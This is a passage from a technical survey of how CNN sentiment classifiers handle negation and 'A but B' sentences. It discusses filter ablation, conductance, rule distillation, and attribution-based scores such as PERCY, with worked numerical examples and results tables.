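Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze went beyond slot scores by switching filters off. Their sentiment networks had 120 filters, 40 each of widths 1, 2 and 3. To test an n-gram, they set to zero the pooled values of all the filters that had selected it. They called the n-gram necessary if this changed the prediction. They called a set of n-grams sufficient if the prediction stayed the same when they switched off the filters for all the other n-grams supporting it. In "soggy and not good", which the network classified as negative, "not good" was both necessary and sufficient.

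The network misclassified two favourable sentences beginning with "not", which casts doubt on whether the earlier result shows successful negation. The researchers rewrote a negative sentence beginning "Not frightening in the least" to make it favourable. The network classified the new version, "Not frightening in the least and very realistic", as negative, but classified it as positive without "not". It also classified "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative.

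Calling a film "not frightening" can be praise or criticism, depending on the film, but "not bad and very comprehensible" is clearly not criticism. So the network's prediction depended on "not", in the sense that an ablation can establish, but the network treated it as an unfavourable word. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze think this was probably because the training set was small, at 2,250 sentences. They tested only a handful of sentences, so their result can't show how common the error is in networks trained on more data.

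### Do the top words in each position describe a filter?

If a filter's score is a sum over positions, the highest-scoring words in each position can serve as a summary of the filter. In *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, Libovický (2019) tested how much of a network such a summary preserves. He trained CNNs on IMDb film reviews, with 500 filters of each width, and turned each filter into a rule based on its top words. One version of the rule required a top word in every position at once, while the other required one in at least one position. He then gave each review the class that most of its matching rules supported.

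| Filter widths | CNN | Rule needs all positions | Rule needs any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 87.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| 1 to 5 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 81.6 |

With filters of width 1, the rules are almost as accurate as the network. Wider filters improve the network by about four percentage points, while the rules get slightly worse. Combining lists of top words with a simple "and" or "or" doesn't capture what the wider filters contribute, partly because many of the n-grams this produces never occur in a review.

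A list of top words also leaves out every word with a strongly negative score. For the "surprisingly good" filter, such a list would not show that "not" suppresses it. Libovický found that function words (such as "the" and "of") became rarer among the top words as he added wider filters, and concluded that wide filters were unlikely to capture more complex phrases. This conclusion is too strong for negation, because a filter can handle "not" through a strongly negative score, such as −3.40, as well as through a high one.

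Marzban and Crick (2020), in *Interpreting convolutional networks trained on textual data*, tested whether the positions within a filter matter. They trained a network with two layers of filters on IMDb reviews and then shuffled the five positions within each first-layer filter. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy fell from 83.19 to 81.37 per cent, compared with 67.93 per cent for random first-layer filters. So most of what the first layer contributed to accuracy did not depend on the learned word order.

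This is consistent with filters that mostly detect favourable and unfavourable words, but it is almost no evidence about negation. Marzban and Crick removed stop words (very common words that many researchers discard) before training. The standard English list in the toolkit they used includes "not", "no" and "very", so the network probably never received these words as input. The retrained second layer could also make up for some of the damage.

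### Debugging a network filter by filter

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, inspected filters to decide which ones to switch off. Their networks had 30 filters, ten each of widths 2, 3 and 4. For each filter, they drew a cloud of the n-grams it had selected from the training texts, with larger letters for higher values. Ten crowd workers judged which class each cloud suggested. If the majority disagreed with the filter's output weights, they switched the filter off and retrained the output layer.

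This worked well when the network had learned a pattern that held only in its training data. For example, a network for telling Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned the names of people who often posted about atheism. Disabling about 14 of its 30 filters, based on the workers' judgements, raised its F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate set of web pages, but lowered it from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original newsgroups.

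For negation, the clouds have the same limitation as lists of top words, because they contain only what a filter selected. Workers would probably also misjudge a filter like the one for "go wrong". They would read its cloud as negative, find that it counts towards the positive class, and disable a filter that is useful on Yelp. In an experiment with Yelp reviews, some workers similarly read one cloud as positive although the network used it as evidence for the negative class. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also describe their method as limited by the finding that one filter can detect several patterns, since disabling a filter removes the useful patterns along with the harmful ones.

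Researchers rarely know what a filter should have learned. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (Ayers, Sanford and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where they did. A commercial filtering service marked which of 28,386 COVID posts from the Chinese social network Weibo contained phrases on its blacklist. It also returned the phrases, so the researchers could compare them with what the CNN had learned. The network classified 87 per cent of the test posts correctly, and its filters' top n-grams pointed to at least five of the most common banned phrases. A simpler classifier based on n-gram counts recovered three of them.

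This is good evidence that top n-grams can identify phrases that matter, at least where the presence of a phrase decides the label. The test doesn't cover the harder case of negation, because a blacklist contains none. Unlike the earlier networks, this one takes its word vectors from a version of BERT, which gives the same word different vectors in different sentences. A filter's score is still a sum over positions, but the part for "good" may already reflect a "not" elsewhere in the sentence. "Not" can also now contribute different amounts before different adjectives, and splitting the score by position can't show which word was responsible.

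## Attribution to single filters for "not good" and "not bad"

Splitting a filter's score by word position shows what the filter responds to, but not how much it changes the prediction. Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan of Google measured this effect for every filter of a sentiment network in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). They found the filters that mattered most for "not good" and for "not bad", looked at which other sentences those filters mattered for, and concluded that the network "does understand negations".

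In Kim's design, a filter's effect is easy to calculate as the pooled value times the output weight. The network in this study adds a layer of ten neurons between the pooled vector and the output. These neurons can stop responding once their input passes a certain point, so one filter's effect may depend on the values of the others. Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced a measure called conductance to deal with this.

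### Integrated gradients and conductance

Conductance extends integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and Yan had published with Ankur Taly in 2017 for dividing a prediction among the numbers in the input. The calculation starts from a baseline $x'$ that carries no information, such as a text whose word vectors are all zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. At each point on the line it records how strongly the output $F$ responds to input entry $i$:

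$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Saliency uses only the derivative at $\alpha = 1$, where the output may no longer respond to an entry that affected it at smaller $\alpha$. The contributions add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

The conductance of an internal unit $y$ is the part of this total that passes through $y$:

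$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the formula reduces to a simpler one:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

One can approximate it by dividing the line into small steps, multiplying the change in the unit's value at each step by how strongly the output responds to the unit at that step, and adding up the products.

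Suppose three filters, P, Q and R, each have a pooled value of 3 on "this is not good". P and Q respond to "not good", and R responds to "good". The later layers compute a score $F$ for "negative" by adding P and Q, capping the sum at 4, and subtracting R, which gives $F = 4 - 3 = 1$. All three filters have a constant of zero, so their values grow from 0 in proportion to the word vectors.

The line can be divided into three equal steps. In each of the first two, P rises by 1, which adds 1 to $F$. P and Q then add up to 4, so P's last rise has no effect. P's conductance is therefore $1+1+0=2$, and Q's is the same. R lowers $F$ by 1 at every step, so its conductance is $-3$.

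| Filter | Pooled value | Gradient × pooled value | Conductance | Drop in $F$ when switched off alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum | 9 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

P, Q and R have identical pooled values, although R pushes the output in the opposite direction. This is the main objection to judging a filter by its raw activation. Because it is cut off at zero, an activation is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the filter counts for or against a class, or how heavily the later layers weigh it. Multiplying the activation by the gradient restores the sign, but P and Q then score zero because the cap stops the output from responding to either.

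Only the conductances add up to $F$. They still differ from the effects of ablation, because P and Q each compensate when the other is off. Switching off either filter alone lowers $F$ by 1, but switching off both lowers it by 4.

The equal split between P and Q also depends on using a straight-line path. If P rose to 3 before Q began to rise, P would get 3 and Q only 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes more generally that the two endpoints fix the total, while the path determines how the units share it. When several filters respond to the same phrase, their ranking by conductance is therefore partly a matter of convention.

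### How well conductance predicts an ablation

The sentiment network has 256 filters, 64 each of widths 3, 4, 5 and 6, and word vectors of 50 numbers. To check their measure, Dhamdhere and colleagues drew 100 sentences at random from SST and switched off the filters one at a time. For each sentence they correlated the resulting changes in score with four measures of importance. These are the average correlations:

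| Measure | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.99 |

Internal influence, which other researchers proposed earlier, averages the gradient along the line but leaves out how much the unit's value changes. Activation does badly for the reason shown in the example. In most of the 100 sentences, some filters raised the score and others lowered it, so much of their effect cancelled out.

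Conductance is a good guide to what a filter does, but the simpler product of gradient and activation is better. Dhamdhere and colleagues call that result partly an artefact, since switching off (ablating) a single filter is much like taking a gradient. The result may also arise because the layers after pooling are close to linear. If they were exactly linear, the product would match the effect of ablation perfectly. If they are close to linear, the extra layer makes little difference, and conductance adds little to the calculation for Kim's network.

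Shrikumar and colleagues found that conductance did no better than the gradient times the change in activation when many units were switched off together, although one would expect it to. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they switched off the 10% of a layer's units that had moved furthest from their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of the units' contributions. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance, 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

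Dhamdhere and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-conductance filters they had to remove from an image network to change a prediction, and the average was 3.7. They give no such count for the sentiment network, but they describe it as more redundant, with a relatively large number of filters influencing every input. A test that removes only two or three of its filters might therefore show almost no effect.

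They also charted about 4,000 SST sentences against the 256 filters and found that almost every filter contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both. This is nearly unavoidable in Kim's network, because pooled values cannot fall below zero, so the output weight determines the sign of a filter's contribution. If the later layers here are close to linear, the same reasoning explains most of the chart.

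The division limits how a single filter can handle negation. To reverse judgements, a filter would have to lower the score in "not good" and raise it in "not bad". A filter that always counts towards the same polarity cannot do both, so the network would need separate filters for the two phrases.

### The filters for "not good" and "not bad"

To test negation, Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for filters that had high conductance on the sentence "this is not good" and got much of it from the words "not good". They found three. To see whether these filters did something else in other sentences, they ran the network on about 4,000 sentences from SST and noted those for which any of the three had high conductance. They then repeated the procedure with "not bad".

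The results for "not good" are mixed. Of the eight sentences Dhamdhere and colleagues print, three contain "not" and one contains "barely", but one of these uses "nothing if not sincere", an idiom for great sincerity. Some of the others contain faint praise, such as "mildly amusing", but "An engaging criminal romp" and "Conceptually brilliant" contain neither negation nor faint praise. The researchers describe the filters as capturing negation and "diminishing", with some stray errors.

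The paper doesn't state whether high conductance here is evidence for the positive or the negative class. If the three filters are evidence for the negative class, they push the network toward the correct answer on "this is not good" but away from it on a sentence that begins "Conceptually brilliant". If they are evidence for the positive class, they are among the filters that make "this is not good" harder to classify. The network's predictions for the two test phrases would have helped to decide this, but the paper doesn't report them.

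The filters for "not bad" look much better. Nine of the ten printed sentences contain "not", "never", "no" or a contraction with "n't", if "no-nonsense" counts. The tenth describes a film as "a rollicking good time". In five of the nine, the negator applies to an unfavourable word, as in "never boring", "never lethargic" and "not too pretentious".

This is better evidence than the published slot scores, which include no filter that treats a negated criticism as praise. But Dhamdhere and colleagues selected the listed sentences for high conductance, so the list cannot show whether the filters also respond to "never funny". A filter that does is detecting "never", which happens to be useful because reviewers often write "never boring".

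These lists do not establish the claim that the network "does understand negations, and has dedicated filters" for them. Half of the sentences printed for the first group have no negator, so "dedicated" describes that group poorly. For the second group, it remains unclear how often the filters matter in sentences without negation and how many negated sentences they miss. Conductance is stronger evidence than activation, because a unit that cannot affect the output always has zero conductance. But it measures the filter's share of the whole score for "this is not good", not its share of the change that "not" causes.

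The 2019 version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, repeats the negation test and its conclusion. It adds that the set of filters important for "not bad" differed from the set for "not good", as expected if different filters detect the two kinds of phrase. These two groups of filters may be enough for correct answers, but they are not a single unit that detects negation in general.

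The conference version replaces the ablation study and the chart of signs with a mathematical argument for conductance and a new test on 2,831 questions, in which a simple classifier had to tell five types of answer apart using only a few filters. The classifier got 86.6 per cent of the test questions right with the five filters of highest conductance, and 54.2 per cent with the five of highest activation. With 20 filters, the figures were 93.6 and 92.1 per cent. These results show that the chosen filters carry information about the type of answer, but not that the original network uses it. The test also doesn't involve negation. Neither version reports switching off the negation filters.

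### The missing ablation

A suitable experiment would measure the effect of "not" on the prediction with and without the chosen filters. For an adjective $a$, let $z(a)$ be the value of $z$ (positive minus negative score, as before) for "the film is $a$", and define

$$E(a) = z(\text{not } a) - z(a)$$

In a network that handles negation, $E$ is negative for "good" and positive for "bad". Let $N$ be the set of supposed negation filters, and let $E_{-N}(a)$ be the same difference after setting their pooled values to zero in both sentences. If the network relies on $N$ for negation, $E_{-N}(a)$ should be close to zero while $z(a)$ hardly changes.

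The invented network from the beginning shows why the experiment needs all of these numbers. Here they are before and after switching off its "not good" filter:

| Quantity | Whole network | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| $z$(good) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $z$(not good) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| $E$(good) | −2 | 0 |
| $z$(bad) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $z$(not bad) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| $E$(bad) | −1 | 0 |

Both effects of "not" vanish, so the filter is entirely responsible for them. But $E$(bad) already had the wrong sign, and $z$(good) rises by 1, so the numbers also show the network's two original faults. An experimenter who looked only at "not good" would see the prediction flip from negative to positive and might report a negation filter.

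For Dhamdhere and colleagues' network, the filters should be chosen using one set of adjectives and tested on sentences containing another. The ranking could use the sentence without "not" as the baseline instead of an empty text, so that it divides the effect of "not" itself among the filters. Because the network is redundant, all the filters in a group would have to be switched off together. Switching off the "not bad" group should remove the effect of "not" on unfavourable adjectives and leave "not good" largely unchanged, and switching off the "not good" group should do the opposite.

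Random groups matched to the chosen ones in size, filter width and average contribution to the score would serve as a control, because removing any large group of influential filters will change some predictions. Sentences such as "the film is good, not long" would test whether the filters respond to "not" even when it doesn't affect the judgement. The experimenter could also copy the group's pooled values from "not good" into the run for "good". If the prediction turned negative, the group would be sufficient for the effect as well as necessary.

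None of this requires retraining. After one pass over each sentence, only the small layers that follow the pooled vector have to run again, so testing thousands of random groups would take little computing time.

### Interventions on negation in transformers

Researchers ran experiments of this type on transformers in 2026. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information between word positions, and neurons then process each position separately. The results show what causal evidence about negation can look like, but they do not carry over to CNNs because the models in these studies predict the next word instead of classifying reviews.

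*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) used 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "indeed" in place of "not". Each pair has one correct answer for the plain prompt and another for the negated prompt. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 preferred the right answer on 95.2 per cent of the plain prompts but only 50.5 per cent of the negated ones. "Not" moved the model's preference in the right direction in 97.4 per cent of the pairs, but often too weakly to change the answer.

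To find the parts responsible, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention heads to reading only the first and current positions in the text. Restricting all the heads from a certain layer onward raised accuracy on negated prompts to 67.8 per cent, so some of the later heads had been promoting the wrong answer. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because that layer was chosen for giving the best result on the same prompts. Restricting only the heads around layer 14 made accuracy fall sharply, which shows that the model's correct answers depend on those heads.

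The same group then tested whether these heads suppress the negated idea or construct a positive substitute, such as "solid" for "not gas". They translated the heads' output into the words it made more or less likely and had another language model judge the lists. Promoted words were related to the negated phrase as a whole in over 80 per cent of the examples, and suppressed words were related to the idea being negated in over 30 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger role. However, the criterion was generous, since an example counted if one of the top ten words in any of nine layers was related. The test would also favour construction because many more words are compatible with "not gas" than are close to "gas". The evidence about how the heads work is weaker than the evidence that they matter.

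Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, came closest to the experiment missing for the CNN. They used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any other city is an acceptable answer. They scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the plain and the negated question by the gradient of the preference for the new answer over the old one. This is the gradient-times-change measure from above, with the plain sentence as the baseline. In Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of ranked neurons (3,533) accounted for 39.7 per cent of the total positive score.

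They then tested the ranking on prompts not used to make it, by resetting the chosen neurons to their values from the plain question. This moved the model's preference back towards the original answer more than resetting matched random neurons did. Selection by attribution, new test sentences and a matched control together rule out the main objections to the filters for "not good".

In a second intervention, Yoon and colleagues averaged the difference that negation made to the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt. Subtracting this average from the state in a middle layer restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. The average comes from questions with many different answers, so it cannot simply be a record of one phrase, a possibility that a list of top n-grams can never rule out.

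Their account differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that the model weakens its retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes a favoured member of the same category, such as "Paris". On this view suppression is essential, and negation fails when the original answer has too much support. Models did repeat the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. The two groups used different models and different kinds of prompt, so their accounts could both be right for their own cases. Yoon and colleagues also traced the mechanism only in cases where the model gave a suitable new answer, and even recent commercial models often don't change their answer under negation. Among the cases each model first got right, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 per cent.

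An intervention is only as informative as the score that measures its effect. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The researchers built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. Their main experiment used sentences about abilities, with 938 pairs to find influential attention heads and another 402 to test them. Switching off the chosen heads, mostly in layers 4 to 6, raised the study's negation score, while switching off random heads had almost no effect.

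The score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative beginning minus its log-probability after the negated one. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive value as a failure. But a model that handles negation correctly should give "Paris" a lower probability after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which makes the score positive. If the targets are true completions of this kind, the reported failure rate of 100 per cent on capitals means that GPT-2 always lowered the target's probability after negation, as it should. The rise after ablation would then mean that removing the heads strengthened the response to negation. Al Mofael and colleagues themselves suggest at one point that the heads mainly favour affirmative statements and that removing them can help.

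On an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, the effect reversed, and the average score fell from 0.762 to 0.755. Restoring the heads' values from the affirmative sentences brought it to 0.764. The experiment supports the claim that these heads influence the score on the researchers' own sentences, but a change of 0.007 in the opposite direction is little reason to call them a general circuit for negation.

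Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested finding the negator and finding its scope as separate tasks. They gave two language models, GPT-J and Qwen3, ten worked examples of a task and extracted an internal state that summarised the examples. They then inserted this state while the model processed a new sentence without examples. On sentences that the models could handle with examples, GPT-J named the negator in about 90 per cent of cases using the inserted state, and Qwen3 in about 80 per cent. Success at marking the scope ranged from 0 to 50 per cent.

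The longer answers that scope requires may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the effect on GPT-J remained minimal when the model had to give only the last word of the scope. So even in a transformer, an internal state that is sufficient for identifying "not" may be of little use for determining which words "not" applies to.

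## Sentences of the form "A but B"

Like "not", "but" affects other words in its sentence, giving more weight to the clause after it. Koupaee and Wang's heat map for "although" could not show whether a CNN learns such a relation. Other researchers assumed that CNNs don't learn the relation well from labelled sentences alone, and tried to teach it to them.

### A rule, a teacher and a student

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, started from the rule of thumb that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B. They added this rule to the training of Kim's one-layer network through a second set of predictions, which they called the teacher.

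The teacher has no weights of its own. It takes the network's prediction for the whole sentence and moves it towards the network's prediction for clause B alone. Write $z$ for the network's score for the whole sentence (positive minus negative, as before) and $b$ for the probability of "positive" that the network gives to B by itself. With the paper's settings, the formula for the teacher comes down to

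$$z_{\text{teacher}} = z + 3\,(2b-1)$$

If the network is certain that B is positive, the teacher adds 3 to the score, and if it is certain that B is negative, the teacher subtracts 3. A sentence without "but" keeps its score. A shift of 3 is enough to overturn a prediction that the network makes with a probability of up to about 95 per cent. (A footnote in the paper gives another version of the rule, which doubles the shift.)

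The network in training, called the student, then has two targets for each sentence, the human label and the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's share of the training signal in round $t$ is $1-0.95^t$, which grows from 5 per cent in the first round to 40 per cent in the tenth. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions, and it was meant to get the rule into the student's weights.

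There are two ways to classify a new sentence after training. The student can classify it directly, as any CNN would. Or, in a method called projection, a program can find the "but", have the network score clause B separately, and adjust the result with the formula above. Only the student's own predictions could show that a CNN has learned something about "but", because in projection the program does the part that depends on word order.

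On the two-class SST, Hu and colleagues reported accuracy of 87.2 per cent for the plain CNN, 88.8 for the student and 89.3 for the teacher. Projecting a network trained in the ordinary way gave only 87.9. They concluded that distillation had transferred the rule into the network's weights.

The design and the paper's other results gave reasons for doubt. A filter of width 5 covers "but" and at most four words after it, so the student often cannot detect whether a word comes before or after "but". The student's gain of 1.6 points is about 29 test sentences, and only 210 contain "but". If the rule produced the whole gain, the student must have corrected about one in seven of those 210. On the film-review excerpts from which SST was made, the student gained only 0.3 points.

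### A hundred training runs

A number called the random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training examples, so the same design trained with a different seed gives a somewhat different network. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, trained Kim's network on SST sentences with 100 seeds. The worst run classified 83.5 per cent of the test sentences correctly and the best 87.2 per cent, a difference of 3.7 points, or 68 sentences. The DCNN's lead of 1.4 points over Socher and colleagues' tree network is less than half that difference.

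They then ran the published code of Hu and colleagues with 100 seeds for each version, this time training on phrases as well, as in the original:

| Version | Reported in 2016 | Average of 100 runs | Average on "but" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distillation only (student) | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Projection only | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Both (teacher) | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

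When results are averaged, the gain from distillation shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.3. The other 1.3 points arose because the 2016 result was half a point below average for the plain CNN and 0.8 above average for the student. Projection provides nearly all of the improvement, although it had looked like the less useful half of the method. It raises accuracy on the 210 sentences with "but" by 9.3 points, or about 20 sentences. Distillation corrects about four, and adding it to projection makes the result slightly worse.

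So applying the rule from outside still helps, with a gain about half the teacher's original 2.1 points, but the results don't support the claim that the student absorbs the rule. Krishna and colleagues also measured how much projection changed each network's predictions on "but" sentences, with zero meaning no change. The plain CNN scored 0.27 and the distilled one 0.26. A network with the rule in its weights should have scored much closer to zero.

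How much projection helps depends on how well the network can classify a clause on its own. When Krishna and colleagues trained on whole sentences without the labelled phrases, the gain from projection on "but" sentences fell from 9.3 points to 4.7, probably because the network had not been trained on fragments.

A cruder method gives similar results. Gupta, Robles-Kelly and Bouadjenek (2020), in *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning*, deleted everything up to and including "but", in both training and testing. This raised a CNN's accuracy on the 210 SST sentences from 79.0 to 88.7 per cent. On "but" sentences from the film-review excerpts, which have no phrase labels, accuracy rose from 74.0 to 76.7 per cent. On customer reviews of products, it fell from 73.1 to 69.2 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

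A network that never sees clause A cannot have learned to discount it, so these numbers only measure how well the rule fits the labels. The rule fits film reviews better than product reviews. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is a reason not to build it permanently into a network.

### Word vectors that already depend on the sentence

Krishna and colleagues also tried replacing the CNN's fixed word vectors with vectors from ELMo, a language model made of LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. In ELMo, the vector for "fun" depends on the words around it, including a "but" several words away. The researchers continued training ELMo together with the CNN's filters, without giving it a rule.

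They report average accuracy for the whole test set, for sentences with "but", and for sentences with either "but" or a negation. The remaining groups in this table follow by subtraction:

| Test sentences | Number | Plain CNN | CNN with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "but" | 210 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| Negated, without "but" | 237 | 81.4 | 87.9 |
| All others | 1,374 | 87.9 | 89.4 |

The plain CNN scores 6.5 points worse on negated sentences than on sentences with neither negation nor "but", and 9.2 points worse on sentences with "but". ELMo closes most of both gaps but barely improves results on the other sentences. This is the most direct evidence so far that the patterns themselves are hard for a CNN, since better knowledge of words alone should have helped on all sentences. However, the groups may also differ in other ways, such as length. Averaging over seeds removes chance variation from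 training, but the results still depend on which 210 sentences are in the test set.

The improvement gives little evidence of what filters can learn, because the recurrent layers combine the words before any filter is applied. Krishna and colleagues argue that ELMo learns the "but" rule implicitly. Its predictions were closer to the rule, at 0.13 on the measure above, and projection then added only 0.7 points on "but" sentences, a gain that was not statistically significant.

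Their third piece of evidence is weaker. In heat maps of a few sentences, the trained ELMo vectors of words in clause A resembled one another, as did those in clause B. They interpret this as a sign that the vectors capture the "A but B" structure. But the vectors were trained on sentiment, so those in a favourable clause might resemble one another because the clause is favourable, with or without a "but".

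### Sentences on which people disagree

Some of the CNN's apparent errors come from the labels. Krishna and colleagues had nine people rate each of the 447 test sentences that contain "but" or a negation. Raters could choose negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). Most raters were paid crowd workers, but seven unpaid contributors, including two of the researchers, also rated sentences.

The raters gave "The fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious" an average of exactly 0.50, and seven of the nine chose "neutral", but the rule makes it negative. In another sentence, the reviewer concedes that *Son of the Bride* "may be a good half hour too long" and then praises its "flattering sense of mystery". The raters gave it 0.83, in line with the rule, but its SST label is negative, so a classifier that follows the rule is marked wrong even though it agrees with the raters.

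If an average between 0.34 and 0.66 counts as neutral, 70 of the 447 sentences are neutral and four have the opposite of their SST label. If only averages of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 count as clear, more than half of the sentences are neutral. The plain CNN classifies 87.6 per cent of the clear sentences correctly, and the CNN with ELMo 93.1 per cent. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the CNN's poor performance, but ELMo keeps most of its advantage when the ambiguous sentences are removed.

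The benefit of projection shrank as the researchers removed more of the ambiguous "but" sentences, and once only very clear ones were left, projection lowered accuracy. Perhaps both clauses of a very clear sentence often express the same sentiment, so that giving extra weight to B mostly adds the errors the network makes on fragments.

### One sentence in both orders

A network can classify a "but" sentence correctly without using the word "but", so accuracy on these sentences doesn't show why it gets them right. In the sentence about the fight scenes, suppose a network gives "the fight scenes are fun" a score of 1 (a probability of 0.73 for "positive") and "it grows tedious" a score of −2 (0.12). A negative score for the whole sentence would agree with clause B, but a network that ignores "but" and adds the clause scores would also get a negative score, −1, because "tedious" is the stronger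 word.

Swapping the clauses separates the two explanations because it puts the weaker judgement after "but". The test also needs a second pair of sentences with "and", because a network might give more weight to whichever clause comes last. Here are invented scores for three networks, all of which score the separate clauses as above. The second network gives the first clause half its normal weight and the last clause one and a half times. The third does so only when "but" joins the clauses.

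| Sentence | Adds up clauses | Favours last clause | Uses "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious | −1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| It grows tedious, but the fight scenes are fun | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The fight scenes are fun, and it grows tedious | −1 | −2.5 | −1 |
| It grows tedious, and the fight scenes are fun | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

All three networks give the first sentence a negative score. $O_{\text{but}}$ is the change in score when the clauses around "but" are swapped, and $O_{\text{and}}$ is the same change for "and". The difference $O_{\text{but}} - O_{\text{and}}$ is 0 for the first two networks and 3 for the third. If a network treats "but" as a mildly unfavourable word, the scores for both orders fall equally, so the effect cancels out.

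A CNN with filters up to width 5 could pass this test on short clauses. "But it grows tedious" fits a filter of width 4. "But the fight scenes are fun" is one word too long for width 5, although a filter could learn from "tedious, but" to give the complaint less weight. As the judging words move further from "but", fewer n-grams contain both, so the effect of swapping the clauses should shrink, and with filters of width 1 it is exactly zero.

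Even the first network would pass this test with projection. The teacher's formula lowers the network's score for the original sentence from −1 to −3.3 and raises its score for the exchanged one from −1 to 0.4, which makes the prediction positive. The program that finds "but" produces the whole difference between the two scores. Hu and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues don't report exchanging any clauses, so their accuracies don't show how much a CNN uses "but" without projection.

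### Measuring whether the decision rests on B

Later, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2022), in *An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers*, tested 16 CNN-based classifiers with PERCY, a score based on word attributions from LIME. LIME removes many combinations of words from a sentence and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions to give each word a weight. A sentence counts towards the score if the classifier gets it right and the words of B have more weight than those of A by a statistically significant margin.

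The same researchers extended the study to 40 classifiers, half of them CNNs, in *PERCY* (2023). They also calculated the score with SHAP values and with integrated gradients. These are the percentages for five CNNs on 1,078 SST sentences with "but", with the word vectors held fixed:

| Word vectors | Accuracy | Rests on B (LIME) | Rests on B (SHAP) | Rests on B (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
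| word2vec | 75.4 | 13.4 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| word2vec, with distillation | 74.3 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 22.3 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| ELMo, with distillation | 82.2 | 24.7 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| BERT | 82.6 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 17.4 |

Distillation again made little difference, which supports Krishna and colleagues. Vectors that depend on the sentence raised both accuracy and the PERCY score. Across all 40 classifiers, however, the two measures had almost no correlation, and no classifier's PERCY score reached 25 per cent. Gupta and colleagues conclude that classifiers usually get these sentences right for some reason other than the rule.

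Their low percentages are partly due to how the score works. Suppose a classifier judges "the acting is superb but the story is dull" entirely by the word "dull". Clause A then has four words with a weight of zero, and clause B has three zeros and one large weight. An ordinary t-test on these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.36, so the sentence would not count, even though the classifier used only clause B. Most clauses contain only one or two words that express a judgement, so the score will miss many such cases.

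The researchers also found their sentences by searching for "but", without checking that the two parts contrast. One of their examples is a complaint that the sequel *Analyze That* is a failure but also makes viewers doubt their fondness for the first film. The classifier correctly labeled it negative and relied more on the first part. They use the example to show that accuracy can mislead, but there is no reason to give the second part more weight when both are complaints.

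Conversely, the score can credit a network that ignores "but". In one sentence that the researchers present as a success, the second clause describes a film as "awkward, static, and lifeless". A classifier that adds up words would also base its decision on that clause, because it contains three unfavourable words. PERCY compares the weights of the clauses in only one order, so it cannot distinguish between the first and third networks in the table of exchanged clauses.

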